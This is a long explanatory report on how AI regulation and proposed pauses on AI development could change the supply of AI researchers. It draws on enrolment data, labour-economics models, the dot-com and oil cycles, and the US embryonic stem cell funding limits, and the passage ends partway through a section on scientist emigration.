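# How regulation affects the supply of AI researchers, and what a pause on AI development would do to it

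## What is the AI research talent pipeline, and what signals can a regulator send it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is designing, training and studying computer systems that do tasks that otherwise require human thought. AI researchers have usually trained for years, and most could do well in another line of work. Governments help pay for their training, decide who gets a visa, and can forbid particular kinds of research. A law on AI may therefore change who becomes an AI researcher, and where, as well as what AI companies are allowed to sell.

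The question matters most for proposals to pause AI development. No government has ever paused it, so the evidence has to come from fields that governments restricted or that stagnated, interruptions in research funding, records of where researchers move, and the first AI laws. To judge how well this evidence applies to a pause, it helps to know who AI researchers are, how they entered the field, and how a government can affect their prospects.

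### From first degree to first research job

The talent pipeline is the path from choosing a degree, through graduate training, to working as an AI researcher, including the points where people leave. In the United States, a bachelor's degree normally takes four years. In 2024, 2,595 people received computing doctorates, according to the official count in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. At the median, they had spent 5.7 years in the doctoral programme, had finished their bachelor's degree 8.3 years earlier and were 30.8 years old. Someone who picks a subject at 18 in 2026 and follows the usual route will be looking for a first research job around 2039.

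Only 38 per cent of those 2024 graduates had a first degree in the same broad field, so AI can evidently draw on people who trained in other subjects. Not everyone needs a doctorate, either. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matched about 150,000 people who had written computer science papers to their online career profiles; 56 per cent reported a PhD, and 31 per cent had stopped at a master's degree. Most computing doctorates are in subjects other than AI. Inside Higher Ed reported that AI and machine learning accounted for 28 per cent in an older survey of North American departments, though the share is probably higher now.

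Because training takes so long, the number of graduates is a poor guide to what students want now. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers North American computing departments, found that computer science doctorates rose by 16.1 per cent in a year while new doctoral students fell by 15 per cent. The association expects the drop in entrants to reduce the number of doctorates in the early 2030s.

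People on this path can respond to a change in prospects by entering the field or staying out of it. They can also change topic, for instance from capabilities research (work meant to make AI systems more able) to safety research (work meant to make them behave as intended, or to detect when they do not). Others can change sector, typically from a university to a company, move to another country, or leave research altogether.

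Only staying out of AI research or leaving it shrinks the field. A researcher who moves from Boston to London reduces the supply in the United States but not worldwide. A switch from capabilities to safety research also leaves the total unchanged, and some advocates of regulation hope for that switch. Staying out is the hardest response to observe, because nobody records which students nearly chose AI.

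### How many there are, and who employs them

The number of AI researchers depends on who counts as one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a long halt to AI development. They added up the contributors listed for six leading models (470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 199 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3), got 2,708, and rounded up to allow for companies such as Anthropic that don't publish such lists. A small number helps their case, because they want inspectors to be able to keep track of researchers. The lists date from 2024 and 2025, so the total is more likely too low than too high for late 2026.

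Perhaps a few hundred of these people are critical to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The evidence for that figure is weak. Scher and colleagues call it a common belief and cite David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI laboratory and estimated that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge computing budget.

A wider group of about 70,000 people attends the top AI conferences, though this figure may count some people more than once. Registrations at one of these conferences, NeurIPS, grew from 3,852 in 2015 to about 26,400 in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025). This growth suggests that most attendees of the top conferences entered the field within the past decade.

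Most AI researchers in the United States now work for companies. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 US AI researchers to Census Bureau pay and employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. The share of university researchers leaving for industry each year also rose, from 2.2 per cent to 3.4 per cent by the early 2020s, and those who left were disproportionately young. Among researchers under 40, all of the increase after 2017 came from moves to large, long-established firms.

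Pay is the obvious reason researchers leave universities for industry, especially at the top. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the best-paid 1 per cent of researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. In universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Average salaries differ much less. From 2011 to 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with similar researchers who moved between academic jobs, and found that those who left earned 63 per cent more but published about two thirds fewer papers a year.

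The pay records stop in 2021, before the recent boom, and leave out unexercised stock options, so top pay today is presumably higher than these figures show. The study also defines an AI researcher by publications, which misses engineers who build frontier systems but never write a paper.

The career profiles that Miserocchi and colleagues used, which come from many countries, show the same drift at an earlier stage. Three years after finishing a PhD, 61 per cent of the 2005 cohort worked in academia, compared with 47 per cent of the 2020 cohort. The share working at six big technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5 to 11 per cent. These figures exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, so they understate how many researchers join frontier companies.

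The drift into industry may have slowed. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports that 61.4 per cent of new US computing PhDs with known jobs went into industry in 2025, only slightly more than the 60.4 per cent in 2020. Rules on companies therefore affect most working researchers directly. Fewer are affected by rules on university grants, but they include nearly everyone who trains the next cohort.

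### Kinds of regulatory signal

A regulatory signal is anything a government does or credibly proposes that changes what people expect a career in a field to offer. A non-profit's draft treaty is not a signal unless a government takes it up. Different signals affect different parts of a career. Scher and colleagues cite the historical examples used here as precedents.

| Kind of signal | What it changes for a researcher | Example |
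|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Expectations only, until it becomes law | A bill that a government backs |
| Funding condition | Which projects a university can pay people to do | A ministry refuses grants for one line of work |
| Limit on use | Demand for finished systems, and so for the people who build them | A ban on one application, with research on it still legal |
| Licensing | Who may do the work, and after what delay | US rules that require a licence before a firm shares controlled technology with a foreign national |
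| Research ban | Whether the work is legal at all | The draft treaty's prohibition on research towards superintelligence, if governments adopted it |
| Immigration or exit rule | Where a person may live and work | A 1992 US law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists |
| Subsidy | The pay and security of one line of work relative to others | The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work |

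An immigration rule, even if it never mentions AI, could affect more doctoral students than a law about AI. Among graduates who reported their citizenship, temporary visa holders earned 61 per cent of US computing doctorates in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*.

A signal's effect depends at least as much on whether people believe it and how long they expect it to last as on what kind of signal it is. Suppose a student expects to earn $150,000 a year in AI if there is no ban, or $120,000 in another field. If a ban is in force at graduation, AI training will earn the student only $100,000. If the probability of a ban is *p*, expected pay in AI is $150,000 − $50,000 × *p*, which is more than $120,000 as long as *p* is below 60 per cent. Assuming (unrealistically) that only expected pay counts, a bill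 with little chance of passing should have little effect on this student's choice.

The length of a ban also acts through *p*. A two-year ban that starts today will end before a new doctoral student graduates, so it matters to that student only as a sign that governments might renew it. The same ban could be decisive for a researcher whose contract ends this summer. A short measure that is certain to end on schedule should therefore mainly affect people already working in the field, while a lasting one should also affect new entrants.

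### What counts as a pause

A pause is a voluntary or legally required halt to some part of AI development, lasting for a fixed time or until set conditions are met. Pause proposals differ widely in how they would affect researchers.

- In a voluntary halt to large training runs, companies choose to stop the huge computations that produce new frontier models and carry on with their other work.
- In a national moratorium, one government forbids some part of AI development within its own borders.
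- In an international halt that also bans research, many governments jointly limit training and outlaw work that would make general-purpose AI more capable.

None of the three is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their draft international treaty does not yet exist. The three would send very different signals to the pipeline. A halt to training runs would leave AI research a legal occupation, though it might remove some of the reasons to employ researchers. The draft treaty would forbid teaching and publishing banned research as well as doing it, so it would also affect doctoral programmes.

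### Why cause is hard to establish

If the number of people training in AI falls after a country passes an AI law, the law may have had little to do with it. Enrolment in US computer science master's programmes fell by roughly 26 per cent in 2025, and the Computing Research Association points to several likely causes: fewer new students, the graduation of the very large cohorts that entered in 2021 and 2022, and visa problems. If Congress had passed a strict AI law that January, its opponents could have blamed the law for the drop without good evidence.

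It can be unclear even whether people's interest is rising or falling. The same year's fall in new doctoral students followed an 88 per cent rise in international applications since 2022. Departments may have had fewer places, students may have been unable to get visas, or each applicant may have applied to more universities. Pay and technology make trends harder to interpret too, since researchers left universities at an increasing rate through the 2010s as industry salaries climbed and new methods made AI more profitable.

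Economists often turn to difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. With invented numbers:

- Country with a new AI law: 1,000 new doctoral students before, 900 after, a change of −100.
- Similar country without one: 1,000 before, 950 after, a change of −50.

The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the changes, −100 − (−50) = −50 students. The other half of the fall would have happened anyway. Both conclusions assume that the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the law. Nobody can directly observe whether this assumption, called parallel trends, is true.

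Miserocchi and colleagues had to adjust their comparison to make the assumption plausible, even in a much easier setting. They tested whether publishing a paper helps a researcher get a job at one of the six big firms by comparing authors whose first submission to a leading AI conference was accepted with authors whose first submission was rejected. The unadjusted comparison gave an effect of 2.4 percentage points. But the accepted authors had been more likely to work at such firms years before they submitted, so the two groups were already on different paths. The researchers then gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in referee scores, job history and demographics. With this weighting, the estimate was 2.9 points after one year and 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years.

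They had about 18,000 authors to work with. A study of an AI law may have only a handful of countries to compare, and people can move between them. If 50 students react to the law by enrolling in the comparison country instead, the method counts both the first country's loss and the second's gain, and yields an effect of 100. If students turn away when the bill is first debated, the estimate comes out too small, because they are already missing from the "before" count.

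## How do students respond when a field's prospects change?

Any law that made AI careers less attractive would affect future researchers when they choose a subject, years before they look for a research job. Economists have argued about that choice since 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite and many people doubted that American students, choosing for themselves, would supply as many scientists and engineers as Soviet planners could. Later research mostly removed that doubt by showing that students respond strongly to pay and job prospects. Economists still disagree about whether students judge a field by how it is doing now or by how they expect it to be doing when they graduate, and the effect of a temporary pause depends heavily on which they do.

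### Choosing by today's pay

Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, applied to engineers an idea that economists first developed for farm goods. Students choose engineering based on current salaries but graduate about four years later. High salaries therefore attract many students, who push salaries down when they all graduate at once. Low salaries then deter the next students, and a few years later a shortage of engineers raises pay again. This alternation of shortage and glut is called a cobweb cycle because its path on a supply-and-demand diagram looks like a spider's web.

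The delay also helps economists measure how students respond to pay. Graduates affect salaries in the year they start work but can't have affected salaries four years earlier, so if large classes tend to follow years of high pay, the high pay probably drew students in. Syverson's Virginia Tech thesis re-estimated Freeman's model on data for 1948 to 1972 and extended it to 1986. The model tracked first-year engineering enrolment closely throughout. Research spending and engineers' starting pay relative to other graduates' incomes mattered most.

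Economists measure how strongly students respond to pay as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number entering a field for each 1 per cent change in its pay. *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor and Elasticities of Supply* (Freeman, 1982) reviewed the estimates then available. For going to college at all, they were mostly between 1 and 2. For a particular profession, Freeman put the elasticity at less than 1 within a year, and at 3 to 4 over several years if the new pay level lasts. (The paper's abstract gives a single range of 2 to 3.) If pay in a field fell by 10 per cent and stayed there, entry might drop by less than 10 per cent in the first year and eventually by roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

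These figures apply only to new entrants. Few established specialists go back to college to change fields, so the total number of engineers responds much less than the number of new ones. A few small cohorts would probably shrink AI sooner than engineering, because AI has grown so fast that recent entrants make up a large part of the field.

### A one-period halt, worked through

A small invented example shows how a short halt could cause trouble for decades. Let *S* be the number of graduates in a cohort, and let one period be the time a degree takes, say four years. Students look only at the pay they see when they choose:

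*S* = 10 + 0.8 × last period's pay

Employers pay less when graduates are plentiful:

pay = 100 − *S*

Both settle at 50, since 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50 and 100 − 50 = 50. Near that point the elasticity is 0.8, in line with Freeman's short-run estimate.

Suppose a government halts part of the field's work for one period, which weakens demand and cuts the 100 to 64. That period's 50 graduates chose their subject before the halt, so there are still 50 of them, and pay falls to 64 − 50 = 14. Students choosing a subject during the halt see pay of 14, so only 10 + 0.8 × 14 = 21.2 enter. When they graduate, the halt is over, employers compete for too few people, and pay jumps to 78.8. That attracts a glut of 73 students to the next cohort.

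| Period | Graduates, if students go by current pay | Pay | Graduates, if students foresee the end of the halt | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Halt | 50 | 14 | 50 | 14 |
| 1 period after | 21.2 | 78.8 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 periods after | 73.0 | 27.0 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 periods after | 31.6 | 68.4 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 periods after | 64.7 | 35.3 | 50 | 50 |

Each swing is 0.8 times the size of the one before, so the cycle dies out slowly. Twenty years after the first small cohort graduates, the latest cohort would still have about nine people too many. If students reacted strongly enough to push that figure above 1, the swings would grow. Freeman's review concluded that real swings in engineering fade, and that supply badly overshoots only after a considerable shock. A halt to frontier AI development could well be that large a shock.

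In the right-hand half of the table, students know that the halt will end before they graduate. They expect demand to be back at 100, so 50 of them enter, as before. Real students would probably worry more, but in principle even a severe halt need not deter any new entrants.

Most students would be unsure whether the halt will still be in force when they graduate. If they give this a probability *q*, they expect the 100 to have become 100 − 36*q*, and the cohort is 50 − 16*q*. With *q* at one half, 42 people enter. If they are certain that the halt will last, 34 do. A halt half as severe (18 in place of 36) that everyone believes to be permanent also gives 42. How long students expect a halt to last matters as much as its severity, because halving *q* has the same effect on entry as halving the severity.

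Foresight raises entry even if only some students look ahead. Suppose that half go by current pay and half by expected pay when the one-period halt ends on schedule. The next cohort is then 39.7, nearly twice the 21.2 that would enter if nobody looked ahead. The half who look ahead realise that others are staying away, expect high pay as a result, and enter in larger numbers than usual.

### Evidence that students look ahead

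Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, tested whether engineering students behave like this. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, which discusses an earlier version of the work, sets out its four equations:

- The pay of new engineers depends on how many engineers there are and on outside demand.
- The number of students entering depends on expected lifetime pay in engineering, on the appeal of other professions, and on how many students entered the year before.
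- The stock of engineers is last year's stock, minus those who left, plus those who joined.
- Career prospects are the future earnings that students expect, with distant years counting for less.

Ryoo and Rosen fitted these equations to US data on pay, engineering degrees and research spending. They then compared models in which students forecast future pay, use past pay, combine the two, or see only current pay, as in the cobweb model. They found that enrolment was "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects, and that a model with some forward-looking behaviour fitted the data reasonably well. Students tended to stay away when many others were already enrolled, presumably because they expected a crowded market. Enrolment should therefore swing less than in a simple cobweb model.

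Freeman's model and this one can both fit the history of engineering because, in ordinary times, this year's salary is a decent guide to salaries four years from now. The two models make different predictions when pay is low today but everyone knows it will soon recover, as would be the case in a pause with a fixed end date. Decades of ordinary data are therefore of little help in predicting how students would respond to such a pause.

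Graduate numbers can still fluctuate when students look ahead. In *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, Majumdar and Shimmotsu (2006) modelled the Canadian market for scientists and engineers, assuming that students forecast correctly. A one-time rise in research spending first increased the number of science graduates and then left it below normal for a long period, because the people attracted by the extra money stayed in the workforce and took jobs that later graduates would have had. A one-time cut might do the reverse, producing a small cohort followed by a long period of slightly larger ones.

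At the workshop where Rosen presented the earlier version, participants doubted that the model would work for people with doctorates, who matter more for AI research. Doctoral students must forecast further ahead, and they may overrate their chances of a breakthrough or a permanent post. Research grants also create demand for doctoral students as laboratory staff, whether or not anyone will need them after they graduate. Doctoral places could therefore stay full during a pause that left university grants alone, even as the jobs for graduates disappeared. If the pause cut grants, the number of doctoral students could fall at once, even among those confident about the long run.

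The model also leaves out immigration. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) points out that employers can bring in foreign engineers within about a year, much sooner than a new class can graduate, and argues that this makes cycles shorter and wage swings smaller. In the worked example, pay might never reach 78.8 in a country that opened its borders after the halt.

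Ryoo and Rosen concluded that governments shouldn't subsidise training ahead of demand unless they can forecast the market better than the people in it. A pause is unusual because the government would have that advantage, as it decides when the pause ends. Students would benefit from that knowledge only if they believed the announced end date.

### The dot-com crash

Computing has had one large test of whether students return after a slump. Internet companies' share prices began to collapse in March 2000, and employment in the US computer industry fell by about 15 per cent. But the share of first-year students at all US colleges who planned to major in computer science fell by 70 per cent between 2000 and 2005. The number of new computer science majors in departments that grant doctorates fell from 15,958 in autumn 2000 to 7,915 in autumn 2007, according to the Computing Research Association's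 *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07* (2008).

The effect on the number of graduates came later. Bachelor's degrees from these departments fell by 43 per cent between 2004 and 2007, when the worst of the job slump was already over. In 2007-08, new majors per department rose by 9.5 per cent, as the association reported the following year, but degrees still fell by 10 per cent.

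Student numbers recovered later than either theory predicts. By 2004 the industry was hiring at its old rate, but student numbers did not rise substantially until after 2007, according to Stanford University's *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?*. Students who went by current conditions should have returned around 2004 or 2005, and students with good foresight even sooner. The Stanford account attributes the delay to a widespread belief that software jobs would soon be automated or sent abroad, though employment data at the time contradicted that belief. If this explanation is right, students were looking ahead but forecast wrongly.

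This precedent suggests that students might not come back as soon as a pause ends. Even if a government lifted the pause on the promised day, school-leavers might still regard AI as a dead end. However, a law can set the end date of a pause in advance, whereas nobody could announce in advance when the dot-com slump would end. Student numbers also recovered after the slump. Departments averaged 398 computer science majors at the 2001 peak, 192 in 2006 and 721 in 2015, according to the National Academies' *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments* (2018).

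Students near technology companies reacted more than others. *Local Labor Markets and Human Capital Investments* (Weinstein 2022) studied the crash alongside three other shocks to particular industries, and found that the most exposed universities accounted for 15 to 45 per cent of the national change in relevant degrees. In Weinstein's 2017 working paper, computer science degrees fell by about 8 per cent at research universities in the areas with the most computer jobs, but not at those in areas with few.

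Weinstein tested whether students in those areas reacted more because they had heard more about the crash. She looked at students who had gone to college far from home and didn't mind the distance. Those from San Jose and Austin, the two main computing centres, reacted much like similar students from elsewhere at the same university. Among students who were less willing to move, those from San Jose reacted more. The difference therefore seems to come from wanting to work near home, not from better information. Frontier AI jobs are also concentrated in a few cities, so a pause might sharply reduce enrolment in related courses at nearby universities while hardly changing it elsewhere.

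### Oil booms and busts

The oil market provides a cleaner comparison because the cause lay well outside any university. In the 1970s, oil-exporting governments restricted supply, prices soared, and American oil companies hired. In the 1980s, the exporters' cooperation broke down and prices fell. *Industry Fluctuations and College Major Choices* (Han and Winters, 2019) uses a difference-in-differences design and census survey data on graduates' degrees to compare people born in six oil-producing states with people born elsewhere in the US. It groups people by whether they turned 18 before the boom (1962–1971), during it (1972–1981) or in the bust (1982–1991).

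Among science and engineering graduates from the oil states, the boom raised the share with petroleum engineering degrees by 0.85 percentage points, or 93 per cent of its earlier level. The bust then lowered the share by 119 per cent of that level, more than reversing the gain. For geology, the rise was 27 per cent and the fall was 45 per cent. Han and Winters think the true effects were larger, because students in other states also reacted to the oil price and the method subtracts their reaction.

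In the oil states, students moved into geology sooner than into petroleum engineering. The first clear rise came among people who turned 18 in 1972 for geology and in 1974 for petroleum engineering. The paper attributes this to the fact that students can switch into geology from a neighbouring science, and many colleges teach it. Petroleum engineering has a rigid curriculum, and in 1980 only 15 states had a university that offered it.

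AI research is closer to geology in this respect, since many of its doctoral students have first degrees in other subjects. The number of entrants should therefore fall quickly when prospects worsen and recover quickly when they improve, and some of the people who stayed away during a pause could join later from mathematics or physics without starting again. The oil episode is better evidence about an open-ended ban, or a long standstill like the one that reduced nuclear engineering enrolment, than about a short pause, because each phase lasted about a decade and nobody knew when it would end.

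### Computer science enrolment in 2025 and 2026

Fewer American students are studying computer science, even without a pause on AI development. In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 per cent at four-year colleges, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The drop at four-year colleges had been smaller in spring 2026, at a little over 8 per cent, as ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reported.

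Individual universities show the same reversal. Bensen (2026) reported in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* that Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer science bachelor's degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14 per cent. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes rapid growth giving way to decline around the country. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 the next year. MarketWatch also found that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in their final year and 34 in the year below.

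Students may be responding to fear that AI will take entry-level programming jobs, which a law restricting AI might ease, but several other things changed at the same time. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists affordability and new limits on federal graduate loans alongside uncertainty about AI. Cooper, in *Should you still major in computer science?*, mentions layoffs at technology companies as well as students' worries about automation.

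Nearly all of the 12 per cent drop in undergraduate computer science enrolment at four-year colleges must come from something specific to the field. A general problem such as the cost of college would have reduced enrolment in other subjects too, but in autumn 2026 total enrolment rose by 0.2 per cent and undergraduate health courses at four-year colleges grew by 6.2 per cent. General causes matter more at graduate level, since master's enrolment across all subjects fell by 3.7 per cent, and visa problems affect computing heavily.

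Even so, 12 per cent is an upper limit for the effect of AI fears on undergraduates, because an ordinary glut of graduates would also be specific to the field. The number of computer science majors at the universities that the Computing Research Association tracks more than tripled from 2011 to 2021, to nearly 136,000, according to a New York Times report that deBoer quotes in *Yes, Supply and Demand Applies to Computer Science Degrees*. Freeman's model predicts a fall after such a rise, with or without AI. *Computer science has hit its high water mark*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, similarly suggests that high pay drove the boom and that a shrinking pay advantage may now be ending it, while AI reduces openings for junior programmers.

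No one has separated the effect of AI fears from that of slower hiring and lower relative pay. AI fears probably account for a substantial part of the fall, because AI agents now do much of the work that companies used to give to new programmers, and the fear is much better founded than it was in 2004. But slower hiring, lower relative pay and automation are partly the same event, so a precise split may not be meaningful. Regulation of AI explains little or none of the fall.

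A fall in the number of computer science students doesn't necessarily mean fewer future AI researchers. The Clearinghouse's figures include AI degrees, which US official statistics class under computing, but they don't identify students who major in another subject, such as psychology, and minor in AI. ABC News found that such courses are spreading quickly. At Northwestern University, the number of new computer science majors has begun to fall, but the university is adding an AI major. Its computer science department teaches so many students from other subjects that it wants three more professors.

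Some evidence points the other way. Nova Learning's *Student Interest Is Shifting From Computer Science & AI Toward Engineering* (2026) reports that the share of students naming computer science or AI as their main interest fell from 42.3 to 27.9 per cent in a year, with AI losing more than any other single subject. Nova Learning surveyed only secondary students in its own network, 463 in 2025 and 677 in 2026, so the change may partly reflect who responded. More students may well want to know some AI while fewer want to make it their career, and research depends mainly on those who want the career.

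### China's new AI degrees

Governments can also try to attract students to a field. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which called on universities to create AI degrees. The Ministry of Education approved undergraduate AI majors at 35 universities in 2019, 180 more in 2020 and 130 more in 2021, for a total of 345.

Universities responded very quickly, but this is weaker evidence about students. Approvals measure the courses on offer, and some universities may have just renamed existing computing courses. Chinese students compete for places through a national entrance examination, so a full course may mean only that places were scarce. AI salaries were also rising in those years, and many students might have chosen the subject even without a government plan.

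Even with the state's full support, the first students on the newly approved courses could not start until autumn 2019 and graduated in 2023, six years after the plan. They had reason to expect the support to last, because the plan's final target was for 2030, seven years after they graduated.

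## What do scientists do when their line of research is restricted?

Scientists whose work is restricted by a government can change topic, find money that the restriction doesn't cover, collaborate with people in more permissive places, move there, or leave research. They have more to lose by changing fields than students do, because they have already spent years learning particular methods. The best-studied example is the United States' limit on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research, which lasted from August 2001 to March 2009. American output in the field fell sharply for about three years and then largely recovered, apparently because scientists found other ways to pay for the work. Few seem to have emigrated.

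### What the 2001 policy restricted

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, so researchers hoped to use them to replace tissue damaged by disease. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues were the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells. Isolating them normally destroys an embryo, and since the mid-1990s Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, so Thomson used money from a company, Geron.

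Once isolated, the cells can keep multiplying in a laboratory, and the descendants of one embryo's cells are called a cell line. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced that it would pay for research on lines that others had created with private money. It invited applications, but in April 2001 it cancelled the review meeting days before it was due to take place, while the new Bush administration reconsidered the rules.

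On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise. Federal grants could pay for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying newer ones. Companies, donors and state governments could still fund all of this work, except in a few states, such as South Dakota, that restricted embryo research themselves.

The limits were tighter than they sounded. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) notes that Bush had spoken of more than 60 eligible lines, but only 21 had approval five years later. Scientists had grown all 21 on mouse cells, which made medical use harder, and a study of nine approved lines found serious abnormalities in them as they aged. Laboratories with federal grants also had to keep their work on newer lines physically separate.

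Even so, *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) points out that federal grants had never gone to human embryonic stem cell research before the policy. Scientists saw the policy as a restriction because the NIH had led them to expect more. A policy can evidently discourage researchers even when it increases their funding.

### How much research the country lost

The field was growing everywhere and other countries were investing more in science, so Furman and colleagues needed an estimate of what Americans would have published without the policy. They began with 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list the NIH published in June 2001. For each year, they counted the papers that cited this core, separating those with a US-based corresponding author from the rest.

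They did the same for 51 core papers on RNA interference, a process biologists use to switch off chosen genes. Both fields took off in the US in 1998 and excited biologists, but laboratories could not easily switch between them, and the government put no special limits on RNA interference. Before 2001, Americans also wrote a similar share of the follow-up papers in each field, so a later fall in their share for stem cells alone would suggest that the policy caused it.

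By this difference-in-differences estimate, American output after the policy was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The gap was widest in 2003, at 60 per cent. It narrowed to 33 per cent in 2004 and 21 per cent in 2007, when it was small enough to be due to chance.

Furman and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other comparison groups. One was papers printed next to the core papers in the same journals, and the other was research on adult or animal stem cells, which the policy did not limit. The table shows how far American output was above or below the expected level.

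| Comparison group | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | −51% | −59% | −29% |
| Neighbouring papers in the same journals | −37% | −46% | −23% |
| Adult and animal stem cells | −28% (may be chance) | −36% | +5% (may be chance) |

The loss is largest in 2002 and 2003 whichever comparison group is used, but its size varies a good deal with the group. Furman and colleagues distrust the bottom row because researchers could easily switch from human embryonic cells to adult or animal ones. However, if many Americans had switched, American work on adult and animal cells would have grown, and the loss in that row would look larger than in the others. It actually looks smaller, so either few people switched or the policy also held back related work that it did not restrict.

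The fall in 2001 is puzzling. Furman and colleagues estimate that six months to a year pass between starting a project and publishing it, so most papers from 2001 came from work that began before Bush's announcement. They suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already put scientists off. This can hardly explain a fall of half, though it is plausible, because most of the work was under way by the election. Some of the fall may be noise, since American output was also well below the expected level in 1999, when there were few papers to count.

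*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, by Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), seems to contradict these results. It compares publications up to 2010 and finds no significant overall effect after an early lag. Americans accounted for 34 per cent of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem cell research.

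The two findings are compatible, because the field was tiny when the loss was greatest. Scientists worldwide published only 42 papers reporting human embryonic stem cell research in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a large percentage loss in those years hardly changes the total for the decade. The 34 per cent share could still reflect a lasting loss, if Americans would otherwise have kept an unusually large share of a field they had pioneered.

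The policy also seems to have reduced the work it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis by Moon and Cho, who found that American scientists did about 6 per cent worse in creating new cell lines than in the field as a whole. The effect is small, and such work made up less than a tenth of the field's papers.

### Other money and other partners

Scientists at rich universities recovered most fully. Furman and colleagues estimate that output fell by an average of 33 per cent at the top 25 US research universities and 46 per cent at other American institutions. Output at the top universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, while output at the other institutions began falling in 2001 and recovered only partly.

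Interviews with researchers suggested that the recovery was due to private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The recovery may have taken three years because universities needed time to find donors and build separate laboratories.

*Incentivizing Effort Allocation Through Resource Allocation*, by Blomfield and Vakili (2023), treats funding policies of this kind as a change in how hard it is to secure resources for one project rather than another. Scientists can still do the restricted work, but they have to put more effort into getting it funded. This is easier for someone with a wealthy employer than for someone who depends on federal grants, so a funding limit may concentrate research in fewer institutions even if total output recovers.

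American scientists also got round the limits by working with foreign partners. American papers with foreign co-authors fell behind only in 2001, while papers with only American authors did worse. Vakili and colleagues found that nearly 30 per cent of American scientists' papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. Americans worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields.

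This is a form of leakage, in which restricted work continues in places or organisations that the restriction does not reach. An American could contribute ideas and analysis without emigrating, while a colleague in Israel or Britain handled the newer cell lines.

State governments also began funding stem cell research, though too late to start the recovery. In November 2004 Californians approved Proposition 71, which promised $3 billion for the research over ten years. Lawsuits delayed the money, and California didn't make its first grants, worth $12.1 million, until April 2006. New Jersey had made the first grants by any state four months earlier. Vakili and colleagues found that from about 2007 the number of papers rose quickly in the five states that had begun funding the research by 2006 and fell in states that never funded it.

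*The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* estimates the effect of Proposition 71 by comparing California with a "synthetic" control, a mix of other states weighted to resemble it before the vote. California produced 20 per cent more stem cell papers than this control, and their average quality was about the same. The national gain may have been smaller, because a scientist who moved to California from a state in the control group would raise California's count and lower the control's.

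Countries with tighter limits did much worse than the US. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy, as constrained, typically because they made research on human embryonic stem cells illegal. Between 1999 and 2010, these countries produced 28 per cent of the world's papers on other stem cells, but only 11 per cent of those on human embryonic stem cells. Public attitudes may explain part of the gap, since a society that bans such research probably also has fewer scientists who want to do it. Still, the gap is so large that banning research probably deters far more of it than refusing to fund it does.

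### Job offers and actual moves

Just before Bush's announcement, Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, left for Britain and cited political uncertainty as a major reason. Many Americans feared that others would follow.

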